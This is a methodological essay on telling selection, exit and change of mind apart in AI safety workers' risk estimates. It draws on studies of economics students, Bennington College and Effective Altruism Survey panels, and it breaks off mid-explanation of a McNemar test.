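# Panel and cohort studies of AI risk estimates: telling selection from change of mind

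## Selection, exit and change of mind: what has to be told apart

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Surveys often ask people in the field for their p(doom), an informal name for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome, such as humanity losing control of its future. Definitions and time horizons vary from survey to survey, but people who work on AI safety give much higher numbers than most other groups.

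The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 25% among 59 leaders and thinkers in the field surveyed before a summit in February 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers at large in which the median answer to a similar question was 5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Catastrophe there means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, which requires fewer deaths than extinction but excludes a loss of control that kills no one. Because these figures measure slightly different things, subtracting one from another does not give the size of the gap between the groups.

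The simplest explanation for why people in the field give higher risk estimates is selection, meaning that they already held high estimates before they joined. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has little reason to take a job reducing it. Selection in this sense includes people who changed their minds before joining, such as a student who reads a book, comes to believe that AI may well kill everyone, and then applies for a job in AI safety.

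Another answer is a socialisation effect, in which the field itself raises people's estimates through its arguments, evidence or social life. A third is selective exit. Members who come to doubt the danger, or who always doubted it a little, leave sooner than their colleagues, so the average among those who remain rises even though none of them has changed their estimate.

News is a fourth influence. When a new AI system does something few people expected, estimates may rise both inside and outside the field. News that shifts everyone's estimates equally cannot create a gap between members and outsiders, but it can raise members' estimates year after year, and anyone who tracks only members may mistake that rise for socialisation.

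None of these explanations shows that the high estimates are wrong. Before choosing their field, oncologists presumably worried about cancer more than most people did, and their worry may have been justified.

### Splitting a change in the average

Suppose that a researcher surveys the whole field twice. Everyone who belongs to the field at either date is a stayer (there both times), a leaver (there only at wave 1) or an entrant (there only at wave 2). Write S1 and S2 for the stayers' mean estimate at the two waves, L1 for the leavers' mean at wave 1 and E2 for the entrants' mean at wave 2. Let l be the share of wave-1 members who leave and n the share of wave-2 members who are new. The field's mean at each wave is then

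M1 = (1 − l)S1 + l·L1

M2 = (1 − n)S2 + n·E2

and subtracting one line from the other gives

M2 − M1 = (S2 − S1) + l(S1 − L1) + n(E2 − S2).

S2 − S1 is the average within-person change among stayers. l(S1 − L1) is the contribution of exit, which is positive when leavers had lower estimates than stayers. n(E2 − S2) is the contribution of entry, which is positive when newcomers have higher estimates than stayers. The formula is an identity, so it holds whatever the values are and whatever caused them to change. It does not hold for medians, which most surveys of p(doom) report.

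Now take two imaginary fields. In both, the mean rises from 20% to 30%, a fifth of the original members leave, and half of the members at wave 2 are new. (With 100 members at the start, 80 stay and 80 more arrive.)

| | Turnover only | Everyone rises |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers at wave 1 (L1) | 10% | 20% |
| Stayers at wave 1 (S1) | 22.5% | 20% |
| Stayers at wave 2 (S2) | 22.5% | 30% |
| Entrants at wave 2 (E2) | 37.5% | 30% |
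| Within-person change, S2 − S1 | 0 points | 10 points |
| Exit, 0.2 × (S1 − L1) | 2.5 points | 0 points |
| Entry, 0.5 × (E2 − S2) | 7.5 points | 0 points |
| Change in the field's mean | 10 points | 10 points |

In the turnover-only field, nobody changes their mind. In the other field, everyone raises their estimate by ten percentage points, including the future entrants, whose estimates were 20% before they joined. Yet in both fields, a pair of cross-sections (surveys that each draw a fresh sample and do not link individuals) yields a mean of 20% and then 30%. Larger samples would only make those means more precise.

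Adding one question to the wave-2 survey, asking respondents when they joined, gives the researcher n, S2 and E2, which are enough to calculate the entry term. In the turnover-only field, entry accounts for 7.5 of the 10 points. The other 2.5 points could come from exit or from change of mind. The researcher cannot separate the two without knowing which wave-1 respondents have since left.

Economists arrived at the same identity while studying firms. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) separates a country's productivity growth into the part that comes from surviving firms improving and the part that comes from weak firms closing and strong ones opening. Its formula also has a term for market share, which drops out here because every member of the field has equal weight.

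Melitz and Polanec also explain why the choice of benchmark matters. Older methods compared entrants with a fixed benchmark, such as the overall mean at wave 1. In the field where everyone rises, the entrants, at 30%, are ten points above the old mean of 20%, so this method attributes five points of the rise to entry, even though the entrants are no different from the people they joined. A benchmark halfway between the two means attributes 2.5 points to entry and 1 to exit. Melitz and Polanec compare entrants with stayers at wave 2 and leavers with stayers at wave 1, which gives the right answer of zero for both. In their data on Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, the choice of benchmark moved as much as 10 percentage points of productivity growth from one component to another.

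### What following the same people adds

A researcher needs a panel to fill in the whole table. A panel is a survey that asks the same identified people the same questions at least twice. With a panel of members, the researcher could tell the two imaginary fields apart, because the stayers' answers are flat in one and rise by ten points in the other.

The panel would not show why the stayers' estimates rose, because within-person change reflects everything that happened to a person between the waves, including both news and socialisation. Isolating the effect of socialisation requires a comparison group of people who did not join the field but answered the same question on the same dates. If members' estimates rise by ten points and those of otherwise similar outsiders rise by eight, news can account for eight points and the field for at most two.

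That subtraction assumes that members would have moved like the outsiders had they never joined, and its result depends on the scale. Suppose that members go from 20% to 30% while outsiders go from 2% to 3%. In percentage points, the outsiders' rise is a tenth of the members' rise, so socialisation seems to explain nearly all of the change. On the log-odds scale, which takes the logarithm of p/(1 − p) and so treats a move from 1% to 2% as about as large as one from 10% to 20%, members rose by 0.54 and outsiders by 0.42, so news explains more than three quarters of the change. The data cannot show which scale is right. A comparison group that starts close to where the members start avoids this problem, which is why people whom a training programme only just rejected are much more useful than the general public.

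The entry term, E2, records what entrants say after they have joined, so it can include changes of mind. Suppose a newcomer arrives with an estimate of 20%, moves to 37.5% after three months of hearing colleagues talk, and only then answers a survey. The identity counts the whole difference as entry, which makes a change of mind look like selection. Only an estimate from before the person joined can correct this.

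Estimates may change in less than three months. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for very high estimates of the risk, polled the audience of a public event in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes on why superhuman AI threatens extinction, Kestin questioned him for 35, and then the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers Kestin and Soares could match, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% in about an hour. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% gave a higher answer afterwards and nobody gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

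Selection is just as clear in the same data. Before Soares spoke, the median answer was already in the 40–60% bracket, roughly ten times the AI researchers' 5%. Some of that gap comes from the wording, since the audience had to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and some may come from two more years of AI progress. Still, the people who chose to attend were mostly worried beforehand. The six-point rise is harder to interpret. Little outside news can reach an audience in an hour, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the rise came from persuasion and how much from the awkwardness of giving a low answer right after a speaker has argued for a high one. No one asked the audience again a month later to see whether the rise had lasted.

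Any panel study has to ask whether such changes last. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* tests whether adults keep updating their attitudes as new information comes in or form them early and keep them. Answers to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, fit the second account somewhat better. P(doom) may well be different, since few people formed a view of it in childhood and the facts change quickly. Still, the result is a reason to want at least three waves, because two waves can't distinguish a lasting change of mind from a temporary one.

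The average change also doesn't show who moved, because different individual processes can produce the same average change (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2025). A ten-point rise among stayers could mean that everyone's estimate rose by about ten points, or that one member in five rose by fifty points while the rest didn't change. Similarly, the median among AI researchers has been fairly steady from survey to survey, but individual researchers may be moving in both directions.

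### Entry cohorts and the calendar problem

Panels are expensive, and researchers can't start them retroactively. A cheaper substitute is to group respondents by the year they joined and compare these entry cohorts across repeated cross-sections. Each survey reaches different individuals from the same cohort, such as people who joined in 2020.

Sociologists do this with birth years. In *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, Keskintürk (2026) applies the idea to Americans' support for laws against interracial marriage, again using the General Social Survey. Support fell by 4.5 points between the early and late 1970s, and by another 4.7 points by the early 1980s. The two drops are nearly the same size but have different sources. Change within birth cohorts accounts for 2.4 points of the first drop, and the changing mix of cohorts for 1.8. The changing mix accounts for 4.5 points of the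 second drop, and change within cohorts for half a point.

The method assumes, as Keskintürk states, that within a cohort, dropping out is unrelated to a person's opinion. This is tolerable for birth cohorts, since death is mostly unrelated to people's views on marriage law. For cohorts of AI safety workers, however, it rules out selective exit, which is one of the things in dispute. In the turnover-only field, the wave-1 members average 20% at the first survey, and those who remain average 22.5% at the second. A cohort comparison would show a rise of 2.5 points even though nobody's view changed.

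There is a deeper problem, and it would remain even if nobody ever left. Three things might push a member's estimate up: joining in a later year, when recruits may be more worried (selection); having spent longer in the field (socialisation); and answering in a later calendar year (news). But

survey year = entry year + years in the field,

so anyone who knows two of these knows the third. Sociologists call this the age-period-cohort problem, with age in the place of years in the field, and it has occupied them for decades. Fosse and Winship (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, build their framework around comparing how different cohorts' careers unfold over time, an approach that goes back to the demographer Norman Ryder.

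Suppose people who joined the field in 2020 give an average risk estimate of 20% that year, 24% in 2022 and 28% in 2024. People who joined in 2022 start at 24% and reach 28% in 2024, and people who joined in 2024 start at 28%. One explanation is that news raises everyone's estimate by two points a year, and the field neither selects worried people nor makes them more worried. Another is that news has no effect, each year's recruits arrive with estimates two points higher than the last year's, and each year in the field adds two more points. Both explanations, and any mixture of them, fit every number exactly, so even a survey of ten thousand people could not tell them apart.

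If a, b and c are the yearly effects of entry year, time in the field and survey year, then a + k, b + k and c − k fit the data equally well for any k. The data therefore can't separate the three steady trends, though a sudden jump in every cohort in the same survey year would still be visible. To separate the trends, a researcher needs information beyond the three dates. People outside the field are the obvious source, since they have a survey year but no years in the field. If their estimates rise by two points a year, and if news affects their estimates as much as it affects members', then c is 2 and the other two effects can be calculated.

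### A finding that fits both stories

Most existing evidence has none of this structure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), for example, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning. Field asked them how well they knew certain AI safety concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and its risks. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the concepts. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

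Learning about AI safety concepts may make people worried, which would be change of mind. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, which would be selection. A single survey cannot show which came first, the worry or the familiarity. A few respondents also already worked in AI safety, most of them recruited through a fellowship in the field, and they would know its jargon from their work. The correlations are not strong. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, correlates at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which is about 5% of the variation. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

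Field did include a randomised experiment, which can separate cause from selection. He assigned each respondent at random to read one of four short texts, so worried people could not choose the worrying ones. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Respondents rated their agreement with the nine statements before and after reading. Their views barely changed, and no warning clearly changed them more than the magazine article did. This is evidence against the idea that sceptics need only hear the argument once to be persuaded. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a year among AI safety researchers, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people, spread over the four texts, got far enough to answer again.

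### When arguments filter their own audience

Even if a better survey found the same pattern in a stronger form, with nearly everyone who had studied the arguments in depth believing them, it would not follow that the arguments are good, for reasons the economist Philip Trammell has explained.

Suppose people meet an unusual claim and hear a first round of arguments for it. How convincing a round seems to each person is its true strength plus some random error. Those who find it unconvincing leave. The rest raise objections and hear a second round in reply, and so on. For example, if 1,000 people start and each of five rounds convinces 70% of those who hear it, about 240 people reach the fifth round and 168 of them end up believing the claim. So 70% of the people who heard the whole case accept it, but they make up less than 17% of the original 1,000.

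Trammell draws out a further consequence, which I find the more troubling of the two for anyone inside such a group.

Of the 832 who dropped out, 300 did so at the first step, 210 at the second, 147 at the third, 103 at the fourth and 72 at the fifth. At each step, most of the people who considered it accepted it. So even if the claim is false, a believer can truthfully say that each sceptic's objection looks weak to most people who have examined it.

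Defenders of the high estimates reply that we should expect many well-read believers whether or not the risk is high. Good arguments also convince people, who then read more and sometimes change careers. Defenders add that sceptics have plenty of advocates, since machine learning is a far larger field than AI safety and its members have their own reasons to argue that their work is safe. The counterargument is that people who reject a claim at the first step rarely spend years working out why, so the best case against it may never get written.

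The simple version of the filter also seems to predict that too many believers will drop out. If believers are just the people who happened to clear five hurdles, a sixth that is equally hard should eliminate 30% of them. Committed believers in most things are more stubborn than that, so something besides luck must keep them believing. It could be evidence they have seen or friends they don't want to disappoint.

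Trammell's test is to imagine choosing people at random and making them hear the whole case. Field's reading exercise was a five-minute version of this. Nobody can compel a random sample to sit through a year of arguments, so in practice selection continues, even after a person is hired. Between two waves of a panel, a member at 20% might hear a sixth argument at work, reject it, fall to 5% and resign. The last estimate on file is still 20%, so the exit term does not count this person as a doubter who left, and the stayers' average never includes the change of mind. Researchers would have to keep surveying people after they quit to detect it.

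## How the question was answered for economics students and college politics

Researchers have already separated selection from change of mind in groups that are easier to reach than AI safety researchers. The most evidence concerns economics students, who tend to give away less money than other students. Less generous people may choose economics, or the courses, which often assume that people care only about their own gain, may make students less generous. A psychologist at a small women's college in the 1930s faced the same question about political views and got a very different answer.

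### Economics students

The early studies compared people who had studied economics with people who hadn't. In 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames asked students to divide some money between a private account and a shared pot, which grew and was then split equally among everyone. Graduate students in economics put about a fifth of their money in the pot, and everyone else put in more than two fifths. But men cooperate less in games like this whatever they study. Frank, Gilovich and Regan point out in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993) that the graduate economists were mostly men, while the others were high-school students and undergraduates, half of them women.

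Frank and his co-authors ran their own experiment with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate. Mutual cooperation paid $2 each and mutual defection $1 each, while a lone defector took $3 and left the other player with nothing. Over 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. A regression that adjusted for sex, year of study and the version of the game put the gap at about 17 points. (When players could promise each other to cooperate, it nearly vanished.)

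To find out where the gap came from, Frank and colleagues first compared younger students with older ones. In the games without promises, the defection rate among non-economists was 53.7% in the first two years of college and 40.2% in the last two. Among economics majors it was 73.7% and 70.0%. So other students seem to grow more cooperative with age while economics majors don't, as one would expect if the training has an effect. But the gap was already 20 points in the first two years, about two thirds of the roughly 30-point gap in the last two. The older students were also different people from the younger ones, so the same rates could appear without any student's character changing if cooperative students tend to drop economics after a year.

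Their last test did follow individuals. In September and again in December, students in two introductory microeconomics classes and an astronomy class said how likely they would be to return a lost envelope containing $100, or to tell a supplier that it had shipped ten computers but billed for nine. More students moved towards dishonest answers in the economics classes than in astronomy, and most of all in the class whose lecturer dwelt on the prisoner's dilemma. The design is good because it has a starting measurement and a comparison group, but the outcome measure is weak. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and the published results show how many students moved in each class but not how far.

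Frank and colleagues thought their evidence for a training effect was weaker than their evidence for a gap. But according to Frey and Meier (2003), their paper persuaded most of the academic community that studying economics makes students less cooperative, even though an earlier bargaining experiment by John Carter and Michael Irons had concluded that economists are "born, not made".

Frey and Meier studied real donations. The University of Zurich regularly asks its students whether they want to give small sums to two funds, one offering cheap loans to needy students and one supporting foreigners who study there. Using more than 96,500 observations, Frey and Meier found that economics students were about as generous as the average student. Business students gave less, which they attributed to who enrols in business courses, as they found no sign that the teaching was responsible.

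Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, used similar records from the University of Washington, where students registering for classes online could donate $3 to either of two campaign groups. The records covered 8,743 students between 1999 and 2002 and showed whether and when each took economics. Bauman (2011), in *The Dismal Education*, reports that in a given term about 5% of economics majors gave to the first group, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For the second group, the figures were 10% and almost 15%.

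Because the records followed each student over time, Bauman and Rose could check whether giving fell after a student took economics. It fell significantly among students who majored in something else, but not among economics majors, so the majors' low giving looks like selection. Bauman suggests two explanations for this difference: future majors may be less generous to begin with, or they may have lost some of their generosity in high school, where many students first meet economics. If the second explanation is right, part of what the study counts as selection is a change of mind that happened before the records began.

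Critics also objected that declining to give $3 to a left-leaning campaign group may reflect a student's politics rather than selfishness. Bauman, in his literature review *Are economists selfish?*, accepts that this is possible but finds it implausible in light of the earlier experiments. The finding that non-majors gave less after a course still stands, but the objection leaves open whether they had become more selfish or more right-wing.

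In *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (2024), Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues measured selfishness and politics separately. They surveyed students in four intermediate microeconomics classes and one nutrition class at the University of Massachusetts Amherst at the start and end of a semester. Of 295 enrolled students, 207 completed the survey. The students played games for real money, guessed how generously other people would play, and answered questions about regulation, markets, trust in government and immigration.

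The analysis rests on one equation, which Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019), in *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, set out when presenting early results:

y_it = α_i + γ·Post_t + β·(Econ_i × Post_t) + u_it

Here y_it is student i's answer at time t. The term α_i is that student's baseline, which absorbs every fixed trait, including whatever drew the student to economics. Post_t is 0 at the start of the semester and 1 at the end, so γ is the change that both groups share. Econ_i is 1 for economics students, so β is the extra change among them, and u_it is random error. If the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the course, β is its effect.

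β was indistinguishable from zero for generosity and for beliefs about other people's generosity, whether the course was conventional or built on a less orthodox curriculum. Girardi (2024) reports in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* that the economics students already differed from the nutrition students on the first day of the semester. They had a far more favourable opinion of markets and were slightly less generous and slightly further to the right.

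The one possible exception was a statement that the country should bar immigrants unless they can show they will improve residents' quality of life. Economics students' agreement rose by 0.33 standard deviations relative to the nutrition class (standard error 0.13). After correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value was 0.09, so this may be chance. If the standard errors for the other outcomes were similar, the study could easily have missed effects smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation.

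The conclusion in this literature changed when studies used each student's own earlier behaviour as the baseline. Nearly every study finds a gap between economists and others, but among students who have committed to economics, little of that gap seems to develop during their courses. Training effects appear in Cornell's introductory classes and among Washington's non-majors, two groups that may have been studying economics for the first time. Students in an intermediate course have usually taken an introductory one. All of these results are consistent with economics changing people a little when they first study it and hardly at all afterwards.

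The same could easily happen with p(doom). If the field's arguments changed people's estimates before they applied for an AI safety job, a survey that started on their first day would count that change as selection.

*Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025) compared 218 business and social work students in Berlin, some in their first term and others in their last, instead of following the same students over time. First-term business students were roughly twice as likely as first-term social work students to keep all the money in a sharing game. In the final term, business students were three times as likely to do so. Petersen and colleagues attribute about half of the final difference to selection and half to training. They argue that dropouts don't explain the result, because first-term and final-term students had similar broader values. This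 similarity supports their argument only indirectly, since nobody interviewed the students who dropped out. *The causal impact of economics education on decision-making* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2021) made a stronger comparison, between Chinese students just above and just below the exam score needed to study economics or business. It found no difference in how generously the two groups played.

The result also may not carry over to AI because generosity is a preference, while p(doom) is a belief about the world, and teaching may affect beliefs more. In *Economics students*, Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2021) surveyed over 500 students and found that economics students were more self-interested than their peers from the first year. But only the senior economics students were more likely than their peers to think that higher unemployment benefits would make people unwilling to work. They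 conclude that people choose economics because of their preferences and acquire their beliefs from their education. However, their survey compared different students in different years of study, so it has the same weakness as the Berlin study, and Girardi and colleagues found no change in beliefs about other people's selfishness. It is still unclear whether beliefs are easier to teach than preferences.

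### Bennington College

Students' political views changed a great deal at Bennington College. It was a new women's college in rural Vermont when Theodore Newcomb, a young social psychologist on its staff, began measuring students' attitudes in 1935. Most students came from wealthy, conservative families and shared their families' politics when they arrived, but most of their teachers were liberals who liked to talk about the New Deal.

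Before the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured Alf Landon, the Republican candidate, compared with 43% of second-years and 15% of third- and fourth-years. All of them answered in the same autumn, so news can't account for the difference. A change in the kind of student the college attracted probably can't either, because most parents favoured Landon whichever year their daughter was in. The parents' views are a rough guide to what the older students would have said on arrival.

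Conservative students might still have left early, which would make the older classes look more liberal even if nobody had changed their mind. Newcomb dealt with this by measuring the same women on arrival and again shortly before they graduated, and found that those who stayed had moved to the left.

Newcomb traced the women again in the early 1960s to see whether the change had lasted, and in the 1980s he, Duane Alwin and Ronald Cohen set out to telephone about 400 who were still alive. Their book, *Political Attitudes over the Lifespan* (1991), reports that most had kept the politics they acquired at college. In the 1984 election about three quarters of them preferred Walter Mondale, the Democrat, to Ronald Reagan, compared with about a quarter of other women of similar age and education.

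The women's new views seem to have lasted partly because they chose company that suited those views. In the 1960s Newcomb found that those who had stayed liberal tended to have liberal husbands and friends. So college changed their minds, and their selection of husbands and friends then helped to keep them changed. Someone who becomes worried about AI and then takes a job among worried colleagues may go through the same sequence, but a survey of that person at work would show only the final stage.

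Since every student leaves college, the later rounds were necessarily surveys of women who had left. The 1984 figures are good evidence of real conviction because the women answered decades after their professors and classmates had stopped mattering to them. The later rounds did not include women who left before graduating. Alwin and his colleagues described the women they planned to call as graduates, and a list of graduates would not include a student who transferred after a year because she couldn't stand the campus politics.

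Girardi's economics students attended a class a few times a week for one semester, while Newcomb's Bennington students lived on a small, isolated campus for four years, starting at about 18. A job in AI safety, where colleagues are often friends, is probably closer to Bennington in intensity, although most people who take one are older than 18. Hardly anyone chose Bennington because she already agreed with its professors, whereas worry about AI is an obvious reason to work on AI safety. Selection should therefore be much stronger in AI safety, and Bennington can't show how much change would remain there after accounting for selection.

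### Lasting change or temporary movement

Girardi and colleagues measured their students only twice, so they could not have told a lasting change from a passing one. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) devised a test that can tell them apart in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. The finding mentioned earlier, that Americans' answers to 183 survey questions look more settled than changeable, comes from this test. It compares two simple models of how a person answers the same question year after year.

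Active updating: y_t = y_(t−1) + v_t

Settled disposition: y_t = U + v_t

In both models, y_t is a person's answer at time t and v_t is whatever is new at that time. Under active updating, a person adds the new considerations to their last answer, and the result is the starting point for next time. Under a settled disposition, each person has a fixed baseline U. New considerations move the answer away from U for a while, and then it drifts back.

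Three waves are enough to tell the models apart. Suppose someone gives a p(doom) of 10% in the first wave and 30% in the second. If the person is updating, the best guess for the third wave is 30%, because the first answer no longer matters. If the person is fluctuating around a baseline, the best guess is the average of the two, 20%. Kiley and Vaisey combine both possibilities in one formula:

predicted y_3 = α + β[φ·y_2 + (1 − φ)·y_1]

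φ is the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. If people have settled dispositions, both earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. The closer φ is to 1, the stronger the evidence of updating. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and α is a constant.

For about 40% of the questions, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating, and most values of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6. One example is whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves. If all of those changes were temporary or mistaken, about 129 people would have repeated the new answer in the third wave by chance, but 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, under 1% of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good. The figure did not exceed 5% on any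 question.

The exceptions to this pattern suggest that p(doom) could still change in adulthood. Confidence in the executive branch of government had the highest φ of any question. The evidence for this came almost entirely from the panel in which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two waves. In that panel φ was 0.95, compared with 0.57 in a later panel with Obama in office throughout. People were judging a different president after the first wave, just as someone asked about AI in 2022 and again in 2026 is judging very different machines. Attitudes to gay rights also showed lasting change, at a time when political leaders were publicly changing their positions. So did habits that other people help to maintain, such as going to church, and joining a professional field would fall into this category.

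Age also matters for some questions. Evidence of lasting change in whether people call themselves liberal or conservative disappeared after age 30. This fits the Bennington findings and suggests that people who enter a field as students may be more open to its influence. But *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that the view of adults' attitudes as settled comes from panels that run for only a few years, and that longer panels show attitudes shifting after major life transitions. Starting a career in AI safety could be such a transition. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* proposes asking how much of the difference between people comes from change in adulthood, because we learn little about the importance of change from finding that some occurs.

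In a p(doom) panel, the test can miss a lasting change that everybody shares. If news permanently raises everybody's estimate by ten points, the constant α absorbs the rise and φ can stay at 0.5, so researchers would have to examine the average separately. Noisy answers also pull φ towards 0.5. P(doom) is hard to state precisely, and someone who says 10% one year and 20% the next may only be rounding a vague feeling differently. But a few people who make large, lasting changes can raise φ even if most respondents only fluctuate.

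### What the successful designs share

Researchers came closest to an answer when they measured people before they entered, or as soon after as possible, compared them with people who had not entered, and kept track of those who left. Measuring people before they enter is the hardest of these steps. Newcomb could test new students on arrival because a college has an admission date, and few of them had been taught by liberal professors before. AI safety has no such clear starting point. A useful first measurement would have to reach people while they were still merely curious, perhaps when they first signed up for a reading group, and include many who never went further.

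Girardi and colleagues used nutrition students as their comparison group, who spent the same semester at the same university but had different interests from the start. Chen and colleagues' groups were more closely matched because their exam scores differed by only a few points.

The designs differ most in how well they track people who leave. Girardi's figures cover only students who answered at both the start and the end of the semester, which leaves out 88 of the 295 enrolled. Bauman and Rose could follow leavers more easily because the university asked every student about donations at registration, whatever they were studying. A student who switched from economics to history would see the same two requests for $3 the next term. No institution routinely asks former AI safety researchers for their p(doom), so anyone studying them would have to find them first.

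## The Effective Altruism Survey and its matched respondents

Former AI safety researchers may be hard to find, but people on the edge of the field have answered the same question about AI in the Effective Altruism Survey for about a decade. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers, and many people who work on AI safety came to the field through it. Most respondents never take a job in AI safety, so the survey reaches people while AI is still one of several causes they might choose.

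Rethink Charity, a nonprofit, ran the early rounds with volunteers, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the survey now. The survey took place in 2014 and 2015, every year from 2017 to 2020, and again in 2022 and 2024. No list of effective altruists exists to sample at random, so the organisers post links where they expect to find them. Of the 2,056 people who answered in 2020, 465 came through the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, 407 through the movement's online forum and 313 through local groups, according to Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*. Another 219 followed an email sent to people who had answered an earlier round.

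Respondents rate how much effective altruists should prioritise each of several causes, such as global poverty, animal welfare and reducing risks from AI. The five options run from giving the cause no resources to making it the top priority, with "near-top priority" just below the top. Respondents can give several causes the same rating. The 2014 round offered only a yes or no for each cause, so the trend starts in 2015.

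A respondent's priority rating for AI depends on more than their p(doom). Someone who puts the risk at 5% may call AI the top priority because so few people work on it, while someone at 50% may rate it low because they think nothing will help. Ratings also depend on how much money a cause already has and how attractive the other causes look. A rise in AI's rating probably means some people have become more worried, but nobody can convert it into percentage points of risk.

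### How AI's rating rose

Global poverty dominated the early surveys, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. AI's average rating has climbed steadily since then. In 2018, no more than 48% of respondents called AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 65% for global poverty. In 2024, about 1,850 people rated the causes, and the figure was about 70% for both. That year, 35% of respondents gave AI the highest rating, and 30% gave it to global health and poverty.

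The survey team also asks people how engaged they are with effective altruism, on a five-level scale from not at all to highly, and counts the top two levels as high engagement. In 2024, engagement predicted people's priorities better than age, gender or the year they got involved. Highly engaged respondents rated AI higher than the others, and climate change and global poverty lower. They would have given 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, which aim to protect the long-run future, including from AI. Less engaged respondents would have given 29.7%.

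The gap already existed in 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *Engagement*, an analysis of that year's survey, 38% of the least engaged respondents gave a longtermist cause their highest rating, compared with 47% of the moderately engaged and 58% of those more engaged than that.

### Recruitment, departure or conversion

When the survey team published the 2020 trend, it warned that the averages could move without anyone changing their mind. People who cared most about present-day causes might have dropped out while people who cared about the long-run future joined.

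A reader asked whether involvement makes people longtermist, and said that many people they knew had instead lost interest because the movement had become so focused on the far future. Rethink Priorities gave four possible explanations for the link between engagement and longtermism. Involvement may convert people. Those it does not convert may leave. Potential recruits may be changing their minds before they encounter the movement. And as the movement becomes known for longtermism, people who dislike the idea may stop joining. Nearly the same explanations apply to p(doom): socialisation, selective exit, news and selection.

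Recruitment can affect the survey's average through who joins the movement and who then comes across the survey. In 2020, 57% of the people who reached the survey through the movement's forum gave a longtermist cause their highest rating. Among the few who reached it through Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away a tenth of their income, 25% did. If 200 of 2,000 respondents came from the forum instead of Giving What We Can, the overall figure would rise by about three percentage points, even if the movement had not changed.

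Departure could matter more, especially in the latest figures. About 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022, but only about 1,850 did so in 2024, after the movement had lost a major funder in the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. If 60% of the 3,000 gave AI a high rating, and 30% of those people and 55% of the others then stopped answering, AI's share among the remaining respondents would rise to 70%. The sample may have shrunk only because fewer people saw the link, but that loss may not be random either.

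When the 2022 results came out, another reader asked whether the trend might be explained by highly engaged people favouring AI and making up more of the sample each year. The team replied that the highly engaged share had grown, from 44% in 2019 to 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022, and that this should push AI's average rating up. But AI's rating had also risen within both the high-engagement and the low-engagement group.

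A change in the mix of engagement levels is unlikely to explain much of a large rise in the average rating of AI. Even if highly engaged people rated AI a full point higher than everyone else on the five-point scale, an increase of 11 percentage points in their share would raise the average by only 0.11 points. Other kinds of turnover could still explain much of the rise, because each group gains and loses people between rounds. Some people may also become highly engaged because they have come to worry about AI, so part of the change in the mix may itself reflect changes of mind.

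Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* reports that 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining effective altruism, but they were relying on memory.

### The 184 people who answered twice

Hurford and Barnett (2017) compared people's answers with the ones they had given two years earlier. They wanted to test a common claim within the movement, that newcomers arrive caring about global poverty and shift toward AI once they know more. Respondents could leave an email address, which the team stored only as a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for a given address. By matching the codes, Hurford and Barnett found 184 people who had answered in both 2015 and 2017.

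Of the 184 respondents, 36 (19.57%) had moved AI into the top two categories and 7 (3.8%) had moved it out, a net gain of 29. No other listed cause gained as much. Non-AI work on the far future gained 14 people, while global poverty lost 8 and politics lost 13.

A paired test shows whether a split of 36 to 7 could be luck. It ignores the 141 people who stayed on the same side of the line and looks only at the 43 who crossed it. Some of them will have crossed by accident, having hesitated between two options and ticked a different one the second time. But if there were no general drift towards AI, accidents should go both ways equally often, as if each person who crossed had tossed a coin. The usual statistic, from McNemar's test, is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

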